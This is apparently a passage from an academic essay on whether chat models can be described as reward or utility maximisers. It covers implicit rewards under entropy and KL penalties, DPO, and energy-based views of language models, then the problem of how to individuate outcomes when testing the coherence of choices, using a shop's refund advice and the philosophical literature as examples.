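This objective also accounts for decoding rules. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats each decoding step as choosing the distribution over tokens that maximizes the average logit minus a weighted penalty, possibly with limits on which tokens it may use. Without a penalty, this gives greedy decoding. If the penalty is negative entropy, it gives softmax sampling, with the weight as the temperature.

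The entropy bonus has an advantage over tie-breaking because the probabilities now reflect the size of rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic policy reveals only which action is best, while a regularized random policy also reveals relative differences between actions. In the example, "yes" is better than "no" by 0.847 when $\tau = 1$.

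But that number depends on the assumed bonus. Suppose the objective subtracts half the sum of the squared probabilities instead of adding the entropy. A reward of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" then makes the 70/30 policy optimal, with a score of 0.29 against 0.20 for always "yes" and 0.25 for an even split. Using the probabilities as rewards therefore works under this objective, though it failed under plain expected utility. The gap between the two rewards is now 0.4, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which bonus is right. The weight $\tau$ is also arbitrary, since doubling it along with all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

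### Many token rewards for one policy

For a fixed entropy bonus, the policy determines the total reward of each reply up to a constant for each prompt. It doesn't determine how that total divides among the tokens. Let $s$ be the history before token $a$ and $s'$ the history after it. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

makes $\pi$ optimal for any function $V$ that is zero when the conversation is over. When one adds up these rewards over a reply, each $V(s')$ cancels against the $V(s)$ of the following token. Only the value of $V$ at the prompt remains, and it is the same for every reply.

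Cao and colleagues prove the general version, in which later rewards may be discounted and the next state may be partly random. Their formula subtracts the expected value of $V(s')$, which in a chat would be an average over the user's possible messages. They also prove that no other rewards fit. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves one free number per state, $V(s)$.

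The choice of $V$ can reverse the apparent preference at a given token. Suppose the model in the example always emits the end token after its answer. Let $V$ be 2 after "yes", −2 after "no", and 0 at the prompt and at the end. With $\tau = 1$, the token "yes" then has a reward of −2.357 and "no" has a reward of 0.796. The end token has a reward of 2 after "yes" and −2 after "no", so the totals are −0.357 and −1.204, as before. The first-token reward is therefore higher for "no", even though the model is following the optimal policy and says "yes" 70% of the time.

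### Why this is not expected utility

An agent that maximizes $J$ violates the independence axiom. In the table, always "yes" ranks above always "no". If we replace each option with a gamble that has a 70% chance of "yes" and a 30% chance of the original option, always "yes" is unchanged and always "no" becomes the 70/30 policy. Independence requires the ranking to stay the same, but it reverses, because the 70/30 policy scores 0 and always "yes" scores −0.357.

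By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, no utility function over the two answers can represent such a ranking. As in the proof that random choices must be ties, the expected utility of a mixture lies between the utilities of the two answers, so an agent that strictly prefers the mixture to both answers can't be maximizing expected utility over them.

One could count "yes, said with probability 0.7" and "yes, said with certainty" as different outcomes, much as the person in Allais's example can treat winning nothing as worse when it is a disappointment. The utility function would then depend on what the model might have said instead, so two identical transcripts could have different utilities.

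Saying that a policy "maximizes reward plus entropy" is therefore a precise claim, but it differs from saying that the policy "maximizes expected utility". The two are equivalent only in the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero with the rewards held fixed. Cao and colleagues note that in this limit the agent maximizes expected reward alone, and the problem reduces to the classical one.

### Staying close to a reference model

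Developers often train chat models with a version of this objective. They start from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that has already learned to imitate text, and train a new policy to earn reward without moving too far from it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's replies, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give the solution:

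$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy raises the reference model's probability for high-reward replies and lowers it for the rest, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The solution does not depend on the training algorithm, although a real algorithm may not reach it.

One can also solve the equation for the reward:

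$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, is based on this identity. Previously, developers asked people which of two replies to the same prompt they preferred, trained a separate reward model on their choices, and then trained the chat model to score well on it. DPO assumes that the probability of a person preferring one reply depends on the difference between the two rewards. The term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both replies, so it cancels, and a developer can adjust the chat model directly until the rewards implied by its probabilities match people's choices. Because the term cancels, the comparisons also can't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

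Rafailov and colleagues extended the identity from whole replies to tokens in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a *Q-function* gives the total future reward of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The "soft" version they used also includes the entropy bonus. They showed that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some token reward, although that reward may be irregular. Adding the same number to all the logits after one history leaves the policy unchanged but gives a different token reward. This is the same freedom as in the choice of $V$.

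They also examined the implied rewards in practice, using a DPO-trained model of 2.8 billion parameters to compare a correct summary of a post about a job offer with one that gave the wrong salary and type of position. The implied rewards changed at the erroneous words and hardly changed for the rest. This was only one example, but it suggests that such rewards can track something a reader would care about when training has built it into them.

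Another experiment in the same paper shows how far the model's policy is from simply choosing the highest-scoring reply. It used beam search, which keeps several partial replies and looks for the most probable complete one. For a DPO model, this amounts to searching for the reply with the highest combined score from the reward and the reference model. The share of summaries that beat the human-preferred ones rose by 10 to 15% when the search kept five partial replies instead of one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered their quality, which the paper interprets as over-optimization of the learned reward.

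The drawback of this approach is that the implied reward depends on the reference model. The table shows the rewards implied by the same 70/30 policy under three reference models, with $\beta = 1$ and the constant for the prompt left out.

| Reference model ("yes"/"no") | Implied reward for "yes" | Implied reward for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 90% / 10% | −0.251 | 1.099 |
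| 70% / 30% | 0 | 0 |

Compared with a reference model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, the model seems to favour "yes". If training brought the probability of "yes" down from 90%, the reward appears to favour "no". If training changed nothing, there is no reward to explain. A claim about a chat model's implicit reward is therefore a claim about the difference between two models, and it means little unless it specifies both.

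The KL penalty doesn't restore expected utility either. If we add $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward, the rest of the penalty is an ordinary entropy bonus, so the agent still strictly prefers some mixtures to all of their parts.

### Language models as energy-based models

In physics and machine learning, an *energy-based model* scores every complete object and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Low energy corresponds to a high score. The solution to the KL-penalized problem has this form, with replies as the objects. A language model seems different because it assigns probabilities one token at a time, without scoring a complete reply.

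In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show that each kind of model can be converted exactly into the other. To get from scores for complete replies to logits, one sets

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_b e^{q(s,b)}$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the logit of token $a$ after history $s$, and $V(s')$ summarizes the scores of all the ways the reply could continue. The end token has no continuation, so its logit is its reward.

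Suppose a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and only three replies are possible: "Yes", "No" and "No, Canberra". If all three have a score of 0, each has a probability of one third, so the first token is "No" two thirds of the time. The logit of "No" is higher than that of "Yes" by $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, even though the replies score equally, because two of them begin with "No". A higher logit may therefore reflect the number of acceptable continuations as well as their quality.

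Blondel and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next token doesn't in principle prevent it from looking ahead, because the right logits already take the future into account. The conversion is exact if the model can store a separate number for every token after every possible text, which no real network does. For real networks they prove a bound on the error, and their experiments use tiny artificial languages in which they can compute everything exactly. Converting logits into scores takes little computation, but the computation needed for the reverse grows exponentially with the length of the reply.

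The conversion also doesn't show that a particular model looks ahead. In the Sydney example, we can instead set each token's reward to the logarithm of its own probability. "Yes" gets $\ln(1/3)$, "No" gets $\ln(2/3)$, and $V$ is zero after every history. The policy is the same, but no token's logit now depends on anything that comes later. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume an agent that is short-sighted in this way, and that the assumption can't be ruled out by observing the policy. We would need evidence about a network's internal workings or its behaviour in new situations to find out whether it plans its replies.

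### What an implicit reward says about goals

Every language model with softmax sampling has an implicit reward, which is $\tau \ln \pi$ for a fixed form and weight of the entropy bonus. Even a model that picks tokens uniformly at random has one, and it gives all tokens the same value. A model that has only learned to imitate internet text has one too. If it repeats a popular misconception 70% of the time, its implicit reward is higher for the misconception than for the correction, even if no one ever rewarded it for being wrong.

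The energy-based description covers even more systems. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) applies it to image generators, classifiers, methods for representing words as lists of numbers, planning and reinforcement learning. Few people would say that a table of word representations has goals, so fitting this description doesn't make a system goal-directed.

Economists and engineers infer rewards to try to predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. The reward $\tau \ln \pi$ doesn't help with this, because computing it for a new conversation requires running the model on that conversation, which already reveals the model's behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that it would help to compare two agents that supposedly have the same reward but discount the future differently, or whose actions have sufficiently different effects. If both follow the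 entropy-regularized optimum, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, or else no single reward fits both. The claim that one reward explains behaviour in two different environments can therefore turn out to be false, unlike the claim that a model has some implicit reward in one environment.

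## Why does a utility over whole conversations rule nothing out?

An online shop uses a chat model to advise customers whose parcels haven't arrived. One customer asks whether to take a refund or a replacement, and the model recommends the refund. Another is choosing between a replacement and a voucher, and the model recommends the replacement. A third is choosing between a voucher and a refund, and the model recommends the voucher. Each customer takes the advice, and the chat ends.

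These choices form a cycle, like the academic's preferences in the money pump, so no utility function over the three remedies fits them.

A utility function over whole transcripts fits all three choices. Each chat could have ended in two ways, which makes six transcripts, three chosen and three rejected. No transcript appears twice. The model recommended a refund to the first customer and rejected one for the third, but the first refund follows a question about replacements and the other follows a question about vouchers, so the transcripts differ. We can therefore give 1 to each chosen transcript and 0 to each rejected one, which is the indicator utility applied to whole replies.

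The model could have answered the three questions in eight ways. A utility over transcripts fits all eight, while a utility over remedies rules out the two in which the model's preferences form a cycle.

### When a utility function exists

Whether the choices form a cycle depends on which transcripts count as the same outcome. The *outcome map* φ assigns an outcome $\varphi(h)$ to every history $h$, and two histories count as the same outcome if φ assigns the same one to both. In the shop, one possible map assigns "refund" to every transcript that ends by recommending the refund, and treats the other two remedies the same way.

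In a record of strict choices, the model prefers each history it picks to everything else on the menu. For each rejected option, we can draw an arrow from the outcome of the chosen history to the outcome of the rejected one. A utility function over outcomes can rationalize the record if and only if the arrows contain no cycle.

One half of the proof is that no utility can exist if the arrows form a cycle, because it would have to fall along every arrow and still return to its starting value.

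For the other half, suppose there is no cycle, and say that outcome $y$ is below outcome $x$ if one can get from $x$ to $y$ by following arrows. Let $u(x)$ be the number of outcomes below $x$. If an arrow leads from $x$ to $y$, everything below $y$ is also below $x$. So is $y$ itself, which is not below $y$, because that would be a cycle. Therefore

$$u(x) \geq u(y) + 1$$

and every chosen outcome has a higher utility than the outcomes rejected for it. If the model had recommended the refund to the third customer, for example, the voucher would have a utility of 0, the replacement 1 and the refund 2.

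In an infinite record, these counts could be infinite. But we can list all finite texts in a sequence, so we can number the outcomes and let outcome $n$ contribute $2^{-n}$ to the total instead of 1. The argument then works as before.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) uses the economist M. K. Richter's more general 1966 version, which also allows ties. If a chain of choices shows that $x$ is at least as good as $y$, no choice may show that $y$ is strictly better than $x$. Richter called this the congruence axiom and proved that choices satisfy it exactly when some ranking of the options explains them all.

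Now suppose that φ keeps all histories distinct. When the model replies after a history $h$, each option is $h$ followed by a reply. Removing the reply recovers $h$, so no option is on the menus of two different histories. An option rejected on one menu is therefore never chosen on another, and no arrow leads out of it. Every path then has at most one arrow, so a cycle is impossible whatever replies the model gives.

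This argument assumes a deterministic policy. Sampling can produce arrows in both directions between the same two transcripts, unless the history includes the random draws.

The table shows what four outcome maps make of the shop's three chats.

| Transcripts that count as the same outcome | What the choices then show | Does a utility function fit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three unconnected preferences | Yes |
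| Those with the same remedy | Refund over replacement over voucher over refund | No |
| Those with the same remedy, except that the two refunds differ | Refund (instead of replacement) over replacement over voucher over refund (instead of voucher) | Yes |
| All of them | Each choice prefers an outcome to itself | No |

If we merge only transcripts that share a remedy, we can merge or separate the two refunds, the two replacements and the two vouchers, which gives eight possible maps. Seven of them leave no cycle. Splitting an outcome cannot create a cycle, because both parts can keep the utility of the original. Splitting enough outcomes will therefore always make a model count as coherent, so the claim that a model is coherent rules out behavior only through the histories that φ merges.

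Even when φ merges many histories, a utility function that fits the choices only summarizes them. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare inferring "it is this way" from "we can represent it this way" to regarding a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller.

### Choices that depend on what else is on offer

If we treat all transcripts with the same remedy as one outcome, the claim does rule something out, but it may also count sensible behaviour as incoherent. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa illustrated this problem in 1957 with a diner who orders fish when the only other dish is steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails, and the diner switches to steak. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, the diner believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs or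 know how to cook steak. If we consider only the dishes, however, the diner looks incoherent, preferring fish to steak and then steak to fish.

The economist Amartya Sen added an example about manners. A guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two, because it is rude to take the last apple. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version with the same structure as the three chats. The guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives,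 values or norms.

The diner and the guest respond to the menu for different reasons. The diner learns something from it, and we can describe what the diner wants (a well-cooked steak) without mentioning frog's legs. For the guest, who learns nothing new about apples, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and we can't describe the difference without saying what else is on the tray.

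Both patterns occur in chats. Suppose a user with a headache asks whether to take ibuprofen or paracetamol, and the model suggests ibuprofen. If the user adds a third option, skipping today's warfarin, the model should switch to paracetamol, because warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. The third option is a bad one, but the model learns from it that the user takes warfarin. For the second pattern, suppose a user wants a mid-priced bottle of wine. The model picks the £15 bottle when the choices are £10, £15 and £20, and the £20 bottle when they are £15, £20 and £25. It followed the instruction both times, yet it chose the £15 bottle over the £20 one in the first case and did the reverse in the second.

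The usual remedy is *reindividuation*, describing outcomes in more detail so that apparently inconsistent choices become consistent. The diner's outcomes become "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a doubtful kitchen", and the cycle disappears. Decision theory needs some such detail even for everyday choices. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) gives the example of a person who drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, before an important meeting. Unless the outcomes are described as including the meeting, the person seems to prefer each drink to the other.

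But the method sets no limits on how we describe consequences. In a 1975 critique of expected utility theory, the psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that without such limits, we can always describe consequences so that the choices satisfy the axioms. The theory then rules out no choices.

### Which differences may count

The philosopher John Broome used this observation in an argument about rationality. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two views named after David Hume. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a little finger. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but regard some combinations as irrational, including intransitive ones.

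Broome's test case is a man called Maurice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out Maurice's reasons. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, since staying at home would be cowardly. Write $H_R$ for staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and $H_M$ for staying at home when it was mountaineering. Maurice's preferences are then

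$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". They contain no cycle.

But the same redescription works for people with no such reasons. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If we treat "Fiat" as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative, his preferences are consistent too. Broome calls this the *emptiness problem*. If every such split is allowed, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, and the moderate Humean's position becomes the same as the extreme one.

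Broome's first remedy treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His second lets any difference count, but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes when it would be irrational to prefer one. If staying at home really is cowardly in one case and not in the other, Maurice may prefer $H_R$ to $H_M$ under either remedy.

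Under the acyclicity criterion, the two remedies rule out the same choices, because a utility function that must give $H_R$ and $H_M$ equal numbers is a utility function on a map that merges them. For the shop, it makes no difference whether we treat two refunds as one outcome or as different outcomes of equal value.

Either remedy restores content, but it requires someone to judge which individual preferences are rational, which a Humean wants to avoid. This is less of a problem for chat models, since a company has no reason to be a Humean about its own product. It can say that a late customer's surname must not affect the advice without settling the philosophical question.

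Some cases remain hard to judge. In Filipović's variation, Maurice would stay at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down a real mountain. Broome's answer depends on whether a difference changes how good the outcome is, so here it depends on whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse. If it does, Filipović asks why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen doesn't count as well, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. Broome's rule needs a prior account of which feelings matter, and it doesn't provide one.

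### Testing with choices nobody could face

*Rational preference* (Dreier 1996) defends the Humean view that practical rationality is largely a matter of decision theory. Dreier answers the emptiness problem by letting Maurice split the outcomes and then asking him further questions, such as whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home *as he would if the alternative had been Rome*. Nobody could offer him this choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. But Maurice can imagine an evening at home without the shame and say whether he would prefer it to mountaineering.

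Since he prefers $H_R$ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, he ought to prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering. If he does, there is no conflict. If he doesn't, his answer adds an arrow from $M$ to $H_R$, and the cycle is back:

$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_R$$

Transitivity therefore has content even though the outcomes are finely divided. Real choices keep the menus apart, and the hypothetical questions connect them.

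Mamou uses two counterexamples to argue that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational preferences. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She also loves Rome and prefers it to the mountains. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. When asked Dreier's question, she chooses mountaineering and fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as his.

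Dreier has a good reply, because the question splits the wrong outcome. What varies for Mauricette is Rome. Write $R_H$ for visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home, and $R_M$ for visiting Rome when the alternative was mountaineering. Her choices are then

$$R_M \succ M \succ H \succ R_H$$

The corresponding question is whether she would rather visit Rome without homesickness or stay at home, and she passes if she picks Rome. So the counterexample shows that the tester must know what the agent cares about before choosing the question, but it doesn't refute the idea of testing with hypothetical choices.

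Mamou's other character, Alanis, has Mauricette's reasons and also happens to prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering. She passes the original test, even though her feelings about home and mountaineering do not contribute to her cycle. Mamou considers a stricter version in which agents compare all the finely divided outcomes, but objects that it would demand far too much of them. Checking many hypothetical comparisons is easier with a chat model than with a person, since a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions.

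Herb's case is a more serious problem for the test. Filipović points out that Herb may well prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and may have all the other hypothetical preferences that the test requires. Herb then passes, even though his investments make no more sense than before. The test can detect a conflict within a longer list of preferences, but not whether the preferences suit an investor who wants a higher return.

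We could ask the shop's model to compare a voucher with "a refund for a customer who could otherwise have had a replacement". Its answer would be text after a new prompt. If φ keeps all histories distinct, this answer is one more isolated transcript and cannot create a cycle. It bears on the first chat only if we decide that the quoted phrase refers to the outcome the first customer got. Dreier argues that people can know their own hypothetical preferences fairly reliably, but someone would have to show that a model's answers about imagined choices match the recommendations it actually gives.

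### Leaving it to the agent

Mamou's own solution begins with an assumption that decision theorists usually leave unstated. When they describe a bet on the colour of a ball, they assume that the bettor cares about the money and not the colour. Mamou's *relevance claim* is that every description of a decision problem comes with the assumption that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that he faces three outcomes or four, but he can't say that both descriptions are complete. Once the description is fixed, we can use decision theory to check whether he is consistent. Choosing the description requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou calls for but does not supply.

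In a well-known framing experiment, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects choose a programme that saves 200 of them for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most choose the gamble. The numbers are the same in both versions, so the choices look inconsistent. Mamou replies that they are inconsistent only if "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome for the people choosing.

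The separation of tasks is useful, but it moves the emptiness problem without solving it. Filipović objects that Herb does care which shares stand next to each other, so a description that includes everything he cares about will include that. If all of an agent's concerns count, almost nothing is irrational, and if only some count, whatever selects them determines what is irrational.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory has no criterion for when two outcomes are identical, and that this should be settled by their properties. On Pettit's view, as Thoma reports it, people's attitudes to the properties of a detailed outcome fully explain their attitude to the outcome itself. This suggests constructing an outcome map by listing the relevant properties and treating two histories as the same outcome if they agree on all of them. Ten yes-or-no properties give at most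 $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ outcomes, so if there are more transcripts than that, some must share an outcome. But "the customer mentioned the refund second" is also a property, and we need a reason to leave it off the list. Pettit takes that reason from everyday psychology, but Mamou finds this answer unsupported.

Everyday psychology is of limited help with a chat model, because it isn't clear what a model cares about or whether it cares about anything. If we say a feature matters to the model whenever changing it changes the reply, no contradiction can show up. Suppose the model replies "take the refund", but replies "take the voucher" when the question mark is missing from the prompt. By this rule the question mark matters, so the two transcripts are different outcomes and the replies don't contradict each other. The rule separates outcomes in this way wherever the model would otherwise contradict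 itself.

### Purpose, wording and option order in chats

All three of the shop's chats fit the simple rule that the model recommends whatever the customer mentions first. The first customer asked about "a refund or a replacement", the second about "a replacement or a voucher" and the third about "a voucher or a refund", and the model recommended the first option each time.

There might also have been a good reason for the third recommendation. Suppose the third customer orders from the shop every week, the refund is £20 and the voucher is worth £25. The other two customers have no plans to return. If the outcome map includes whether each customer plans to return, the first customer's refund and the third's count as different outcomes, and the cycle disappears.

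The shop can find out which explanation is right by asking each question in both orders, for regular and one-time customers. A model that always picks the first option will recommend the refund over the replacement in one order and the replacement over the refund in the other. On a map that ignores order, this is a cycle of two, and it occurs for every pair of remedies. A model that responds to the customer's plans will give the same advice in both orders. The map that records plans does so in every chat, rather than adding a distinction only for a chat that would otherwise make the model incoherent. It still merges all regular customers who face the same choice, so the claim that the model is coherent on this map could turn out to be false.

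Differences in purpose often justify different answers. A model may explain how to open a lock to someone who is shut out of their own flat but refuse someone who mentions a neighbour's. The instructions would be the same, but the first user would probably use them to get home and the second to commit a burglary. The model sees only what the user writes, and users can lie. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the diner's steak as an uncertain prospect whose chances depend on the menu, and the same approach works here. Each reply leads to a lottery over what the user will do with it, and the stated purpose changes the probabilities. Two requests count as the same only if the model has the same evidence about what will follow.

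Option order usually makes no difference to what anyone gets, so an outcome map usually need not record it. The exception is when a user lists options in order of preference, because the order is then evidence of what the user wants. Wording also matters only in some tasks. "Take the refund" and "ask for your money back" are the same advice, so a map for the shop should merge them, but if a user asks for a rhyming couplet, the exact words are the outcome. A single map for every use of a chat model would have to include such details of the task.

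Company rules can also explain an apparent cycle. Suppose the shop's written policy forbids the model to recommend a refund to anyone who has asked about vouchers. The third customer's menu then contains only one permitted option, and recommending it reveals no preference. The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura analyse Sen's polite guest by removing forbidden options from the menu before looking for inconsistencies. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this method assumes an agent who never breaks a rule, whereas someone who hasn't eaten a mango for five years may well break the rule and take the last one. Chat models sometimes break their rules too. The method also rules nothing out if people can invent rules afterwards, because they can then declare every rejected option forbidden. It is informative about the shop because the policy was written before the chats.

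### Who could settle the outcome map

A cycle contradicts the combination of two assumptions, that φ describes the options as the agent sees them and that the agent is consistent. We can't determine from the choices alone which assumption to reject, because we can keep either one by giving up the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can only make a conditional judgement: if this description contains everything the agent cares about, the choices are incoherent. They prefer this to treating every cycle as proof of irrationality or to assuming that some hidden concern must explain it.

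The model's own explanation is one source of evidence. If its explanation for recommending the voucher is that the customer shops there every week, the shop can check whether it also recommends the voucher to other regular customers. Without such a check, the explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any reply after the fact.

A researcher can publish the outcome map before collecting any choices. This prevents the researcher from splitting outcomes after seeing where the cycles are, though it doesn't make the map correct.

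The people responsible for a chat model have another kind of authority, since they can decide which differences between conversations should matter. The shop may require its model to give the same advice whatever the order of the options, but allow it to advise regular customers differently. This is Broome's requirement of indifference, with a company's policy in place of a theory of rational preference. If a different shop insisted on treating regular and one-time customers alike, the same transcripts would be coherent by one shop's standard and incoherent by the other's.

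Filipović would rather stop distinguishing outcomes by their alternatives. An outcome is then something a person can choose and get regardless of what else was on offer, such as a trip to Rome or £20. How the person got it may still count, so stolen money can differ from a gift. On this view Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and Filipović accepts that they are rational, which means giving up transitivity as a universal requirement. For a chat model, the advantage is that a third party can check an outcome, such as whether the customer received the money. The drawback is that a preference cycle is no longer enough to show that something is wrong, so the shop would have to look at the reasons behind it.

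The choice of map also depends on what one wants to know. Thoma notes that outcomes need to include whatever can affect the choice in the situations being modeled, so a narrower question permits a simpler map. A manager who wants to know whether customers with the same complaint get the same advice needs a map of remedies and customers. On that map, a model that always recommends the first option is incoherent. A researcher who wants to predict the next reply could use a map with only two outcomes, "the option mentioned first" and "the option mentioned second". This map merges the six transcripts into two groups of three, and a utility of 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the second fits all three choices. The model is coherent on this map, and that claim has content because it yields a prediction that the next chat could contradict, although a consistent preference for the first option is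 of no use to the customers.

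## Is it enough to let utility depend only on results?

The most common way to give the term "utility maximizer" some content is to let utility depend only on the final state. Suppose a traveller pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and another \$50 to return to San Francisco. If only the final state matters, the traveller has wasted \$150. If the route may matter too, the traveller might just enjoy the round trip. Richard Ngo, who uses this example in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), concludes that people who call such trips incoherent can't have utilities over whole routes in mind.

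Requiring utility to depend only on results rules out much behaviour for some agents, but rules out none for a chat model unless we also specify what the final state leaves out.

### The toy coherence theorem

John Wentworth and David Lorell work out what the restriction implies in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their setting is a deterministic Markov decision process that runs for a fixed number of steps $T$. At each step the agent sees the complete state and chooses an action, and the two determine the next state. The agent's choice can depend only on the current state and the time. Utility $u(s)$ depends only on the state at time $T$.

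Let $V(s,t)$ be the highest utility the agent can still reach from state $s$ at time $t$. At the end, $V(s,T) = u(s)$. Before that,

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s', t+1)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states one step away from $s$. This is a simple case of the *Bellman equation*. Wentworth illustrates it in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) with a game in which the player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and applies one of four operations each turn. From 23, the operations lead to 22, 23, 25 and 70. The value of 23 on turn five must therefore equal the largest of those four numbers' values on turn six, whatever each number is worth at the end of the game. So one can catch an inconsistency in an agent's values without knowing its goal.

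The theorem applies the same reasoning to policies. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest $V$ within reach. Suppose that at time $t$ the policy can move to A or B from either of two states, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. The first choice requires $V(A,t) \geq V(B,t)$ and the second requires $V(B,t) \geq V(A,t)$, so the two values are equal. Since $V(A,t)$ and $V(B,t)$ are the utilities of the final states that the policy reaches from A and B, those final states must have the same utility.

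We can state the result using arrows like those for the shop's remedies. An arrow goes from final state $x$ to final state $y$ whenever the policy ends in $x$ from a point where it could have reached $y$. This means $y$ can't have higher utility than $x$. If the arrows lead from every final state to every other, directly or in several steps, then only a constant utility function fits the policy. Otherwise some non-constant function fits.

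*Coherence of Caches and Agents* contains a small policy that fails. With one step left, the agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could keep what it has. This requires

$$u(\text{carrot}) \geq u(\text{cookie}) \geq u(\text{pizza}) \geq u(\text{carrot})$$

so all three are equally good. If we also require the agent to choose at random between equally good options, even the constant function no longer fits, because this agent always makes the same swap.

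Wentworth and Lorell use an even simpler policy, which always stays where it is in a world where every state is one step from every other. Staying in a state implies that it is at least as good as the others, and the agent would stay in any state, so all states must be equally good. A machine that leaves everything as it found it therefore fails the test, although few people would worry about such a machine.

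The theorem leaves out uncertainty. Random transitions would be fairly easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state. Exact optimality matters less. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$, a pair of contradictory choices implies that $V(A,t)$ and $V(B,t)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

### Why earlier rewards have to be zero

If the agent earns a point for each of its three swaps and nothing for keeping what it has, swapping in a circle becomes the best policy. Rewards like these can make any policy the best one if each is large enough to outweigh everything that comes later, as the shrinking weights did for tokens. The theorem has content only because it assumes these rewards are zero.

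They compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but in a region without charges the field has to satisfy strict equations. Similarly, the theorem constrains an agent during the time before anything it cares about happens. A policy that fails the test may still maximize some utility function, but mostly one about the near future.

Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this theorem assumes a utility function. It shows how an agent with a utility function over final states would behave, but gives no reason to expect an agent to have one.

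### A transcript contains its own past

For a chat model, the natural state is the transcript so far. The theorem's contradiction requires two states that can each lead to both A and B, but as in the shop's chats, two different transcripts never lead to the same next transcript.

A comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* points out that if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths meet again, every path is the best way to reach its end state. A reply accepts this as "technically correct". Another comment, on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, applies the point to sequences of tokens and concludes that any language model is coherent, "which seems unsatisfying".

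Requiring utility to depend only on the final state therefore rules out none of the constructions for deterministic chat models. The all-or-nothing score and the shrinking weights both assign a number to a finished transcript, so they are already utilities over final states.

A limited context window changes this a little, because two long conversations can end in the same state if the state is only the last $L$ tokens. But those tokens may have little to do with what either conversation achieved.

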